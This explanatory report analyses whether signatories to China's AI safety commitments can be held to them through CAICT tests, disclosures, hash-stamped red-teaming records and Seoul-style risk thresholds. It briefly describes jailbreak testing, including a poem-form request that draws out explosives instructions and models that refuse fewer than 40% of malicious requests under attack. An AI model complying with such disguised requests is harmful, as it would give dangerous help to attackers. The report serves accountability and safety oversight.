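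#### Did anyone check the disclosures?

There is no evidence that anyone verified the 43 practices. In its January 2026 governance report, CAICT still described verification as something for the future. It suggested that the industry could use pledges, trial environments and cooperation with third parties to run tests, which would help ensure that companies' disclosures were true and their measures worked. If CAICT had already verified the practices, this report would have been the obvious place to mention it.

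Researchers have examined some of American companies' promises more closely. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies against voluntary pledges they had made to the US government. Some companies scored 0% on one of the commitments. The study recommends that companies that make public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify.

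The 2025 exercise met the first part of that recommendation for 18 companies. A score of this kind would have limits, because a company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing would score badly, and one that publishes a good description of mediocre testing might score well. Even a simple score would still show which commitments companies chose not to discuss.

It is unclear whether CAICT held a second round of disclosures in 2026. If it asks the same companies the same questions each year, readers can see whether each company did what it said it planned to do.

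### Which promises could a test check?

The table compares the promises with CAICT's tests. Several commitments take up more than one row because a test can check one part but not another. The seventh commitment and the promise about misuse come from the 2025 Framework.

| Promise | Closest CAICT or Alliance test | Can it check the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety team, named leader and risk procedures | None | Beyond any model test |
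| 1. Appropriate measures for open-source models | 2025 coding test | Partly checked by a published result |
| 2. Red-teaming before each release or update | None | Beyond any model test |
| 2. Safer and more reliable models | Tests of hallucination, code and on-device agents | Partly checked by published results, mostly anonymous |
| 3. Models that don't reveal private data | Data security questions in the AI Safety Benchmark | Testable, but no separate result known |
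| 3. Encryption and access controls | None | Beyond any model test |
| 4. Secure infrastructure and emergency plans | The Alliance's OpenClaw tests of cloud providers | Beyond any model test, and the OpenClaw results are unpublished |
| 5. Disclosure of safety measures and limitations | None | Beyond any model test, but anyone can read the documents |
| 6. Research on frontier risks | None | Beyond any model test |
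| 6. Prevention of misuse in high-risk scenarios | 2025 coding test; "dangerous domains" in Benchmark 2.0 | Partly checked for code, testable but unpublished for weapons |
| 7. International cooperation and public education | None | Beyond any model test |

The promise about open-source models comes closest to being checked. The open-source models in CAICT's coding test all came from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which had signed the commitments seven months earlier. Refusing fewer than 40% of malicious requests under advanced attacks does not seem like appropriate protection.

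The result doesn't prove that any of the three companies broke its promise. The commitment doesn't define "appropriate", so a company could argue that stronger refusals would achieve little because attackers can retrain an open model anyway. Some of the models may also be older than the commitments. CAICT would need to publish each model's release date and refusal rate to settle that.

Assessors can check many of the promises that model tests cannot cover, but they have to examine the company itself. They could ask the named safety leader which releases she has delayed, or try to open encrypted files with a junior employee's password. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, with requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and risk controls. Assessing a company against that standard would check the first commitment much better than any benchmark score.

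CAICT is also building a database of AI vulnerabilities, where security companies and independent researchers can report flaws. The database could provide some evidence about the fourth commitment. If a researcher reported a serious flaw in a signatory's platform in March and the company fixed it in September, those dates would be better evidence about its emergency procedures than a written plan.

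Naming the models in test results would also help with transparency. If a company's documentation said that its model "rarely" invents facts, but CAICT found that it did so in 40% of answers on a fair set of questions, customers could see that the company hadn't described the model's limitations honestly. CAICT already has hallucination results for fifteen models, but readers can't compare them with the companies' claims without knowing which result belongs to which model.

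### Why a score can't show that a company tested before release

Of the six commitments, the promise to red-team each model before release is probably the most important for users, but it is hard to check with a safety test. If three companies each released a chatbot on 1 June, and all three chatbots refused 90% of harmful requests when CAICT tested them in August, the results wouldn't show which companies had done red-teaming before release.

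- Company A's specialists attacked its chatbot in May. They found that it would explain how to make explosives if the request was in the form of a poem, and they fixed this before the release.
- Company B did no red-teaming. It built its chatbot on another developer's open model, which already refused most harmful requests.
- Company C also released its chatbot without red-teaming. Users complained about dangerous answers in June, and the company fixed the problem in July.

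Only Company A kept its promise, but the August scores are identical. A fourth company could keep its promise and still get the lowest score of the four. It might red-team its chatbot thoroughly in May but score only 60% in August, because attackers discovered a new trick in July and CAICT included it in the test.

An assessor needs records from before the release to tell these companies apart. The records should show when the tests took place, who ran them, which attacks the testers tried, what went wrong, what the company fixed and who approved the release. They should also identify the exact version of the model, since a company might test one version in April and release a quite different one in June.

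Outsiders can check whether a released open model is the version that the company tested if the red-teaming record contains the tested model's hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who downloads the released model can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the record. For a model that runs only on the company's servers, an inspector would need access to those servers.

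A dishonest company could write the records afterwards and backdate them. CAICT could make this much harder, at almost no cost, by having signatories send it a hash of their finished red-teaming report before each release. The hash would reveal nothing about the report's contents. If the testing were later questioned, the company could produce the report, and CAICT could confirm that the same document existed before the release.

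Dated records don't prove that the testing was good. A team could try ten old jailbreaks in an afternoon and call the result a red-teaming report. Benchmark scores can help reveal weak testing. If a company reports that its model resisted every attack, and CAICT finds a few weeks later that the model refuses only 40% of malicious requests, the company's testing was probably poor. CAICT acknowledges in its governance report that companies' ability to run their own tests varies widely.

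A company can also test a model and still release it with weak protection, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Z.AI, which signed the commitments as Zhipu, seems to have kept its promise to test the model, since the commitment doesn't say what a company must do about the results.

The commitment also covers updates, which makes it harder to honour. The text calls for "red-teaming experts" and makes no exception for small updates, so a company that updates its chatbot every week would need 52 rounds of red-teaming a year. Most companies would probably use automated tests for small updates and save their specialists for large ones, which seems sensible but departs from the text.

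### Has CAICT started "testing and verification"?

In July 2025, CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the Framework into practice through disclosure and "testing and verification" (测试验证). It has made more progress on disclosure than on testing, but the 18 companies reported on the six commitments of 2024, so there are no known disclosures about the Framework's seventh commitment or its new wording on misuse.

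Testing has continued, but apparently not to check whether companies are keeping their commitments. The tests of coding models and phone agents are relevant to what the signatories promised, but the accounts of those tests don't connect the results with the commitments. Most of the scores are anonymous, so a signatory with a bad score can still advertise that it signed.

The closest thing to a result for a named signatory is the finding that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, weeks after promising to red-team its models before release. The finding doesn't show whether DeepSeek did so, or whether it found the problem and released the model anyway.

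CAICT's governance report describes a pilot program in Singapore that suggests how testing and verification could work. The AI Verify Foundation brought together companies from several countries, whose AI systems were tested and audited under a common framework. The foundation published a report on shared problems and good practice. CAICT could run a similar pilot with a few willing signatories.

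The most useful result would be a table with a row for each of the 22 signatories and a column for each of the six commitments. Each entry could show whether there was no evidence, a claim by the company, a record that an assessor had inspected, or a test result.

Some companies would probably object to a public table, and a few might withdraw their signatures. CAICT has a reason to avoid that, since it drafted the commitments and a long list of signatories reflects well on it. An outside assessor would have less to lose if companies withdrew. CAICT's report mentions cooperation with third parties as one way to carry out tests, but it doesn't name them.

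### How do the promises compare with Seoul's?

The Chinese commitments resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that both used similar language to promise red-teaming, openness about what models can and can't do, and organisational structures for safety. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. Three Chinese companies had signed by early 2025, and CAICT counted 20 signatories worldwide by September 2025.

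The two sets of commitments differ mainly in what a company promises to do about a severe risk. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The Alliance's commitments include risk baselines and procedures for reducing risks, but never require a company to stop developing or deploying a model.

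Suppose a company discovers a week before a launch that its new model gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, and its engineers can't fix this in time. If the company had signed at Seoul and set a sensible threshold for chemical weapons, it would have to cancel or postpone the launch. Under the Safety Commitments of 2024, it could defend the launch by saying that it had tested the model, identified the risk and warned the public in the service agreement. The 2025 Framework would make the launch harder to defend because it calls for companies to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios, but it doesn't require them to cancel a launch if they can't.

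CAICT knows about the stricter approach. In its governance report, it advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept and to let this guide their business plans. It cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it describes as allowing deployment only up to a certain level of risk. CAICT could have put the same idea into the Commitments Framework.

Thresholds would also make CAICT's tests much more useful for checking promises. Suppose a company promised not to release any model that gave non-experts working attack code in more than 10% of attempts. If CAICT tested the company's newest model by the agreed method and got 32.7%, the company would have broken its promise. Under the current commitments, no score can show that a company broke its promise, because the commitments contain no numbers.

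The Seoul approach has a similar weakness, since companies choose their own thresholds. A company could set its threshold so high that no model was likely to cross it. But if it published the threshold, outsiders could at least criticise it for being too high.

Companies haven't always kept the stricter promises they signed. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, though it didn't say which promises each company had failed to keep.

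The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), a broader comparison of AI companies by an American non-profit, had similar results. It put Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud well behind the top three companies. Companies at this lower level had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, safety frameworks, and arrangements such as whistleblowing policies, though some were improving. The gaps weren't limited to Chinese companies, since Meta and xAI were in the same group. The index doesn't grade companies on the Alliance's commitments, but risk management and disclosure are central to both.
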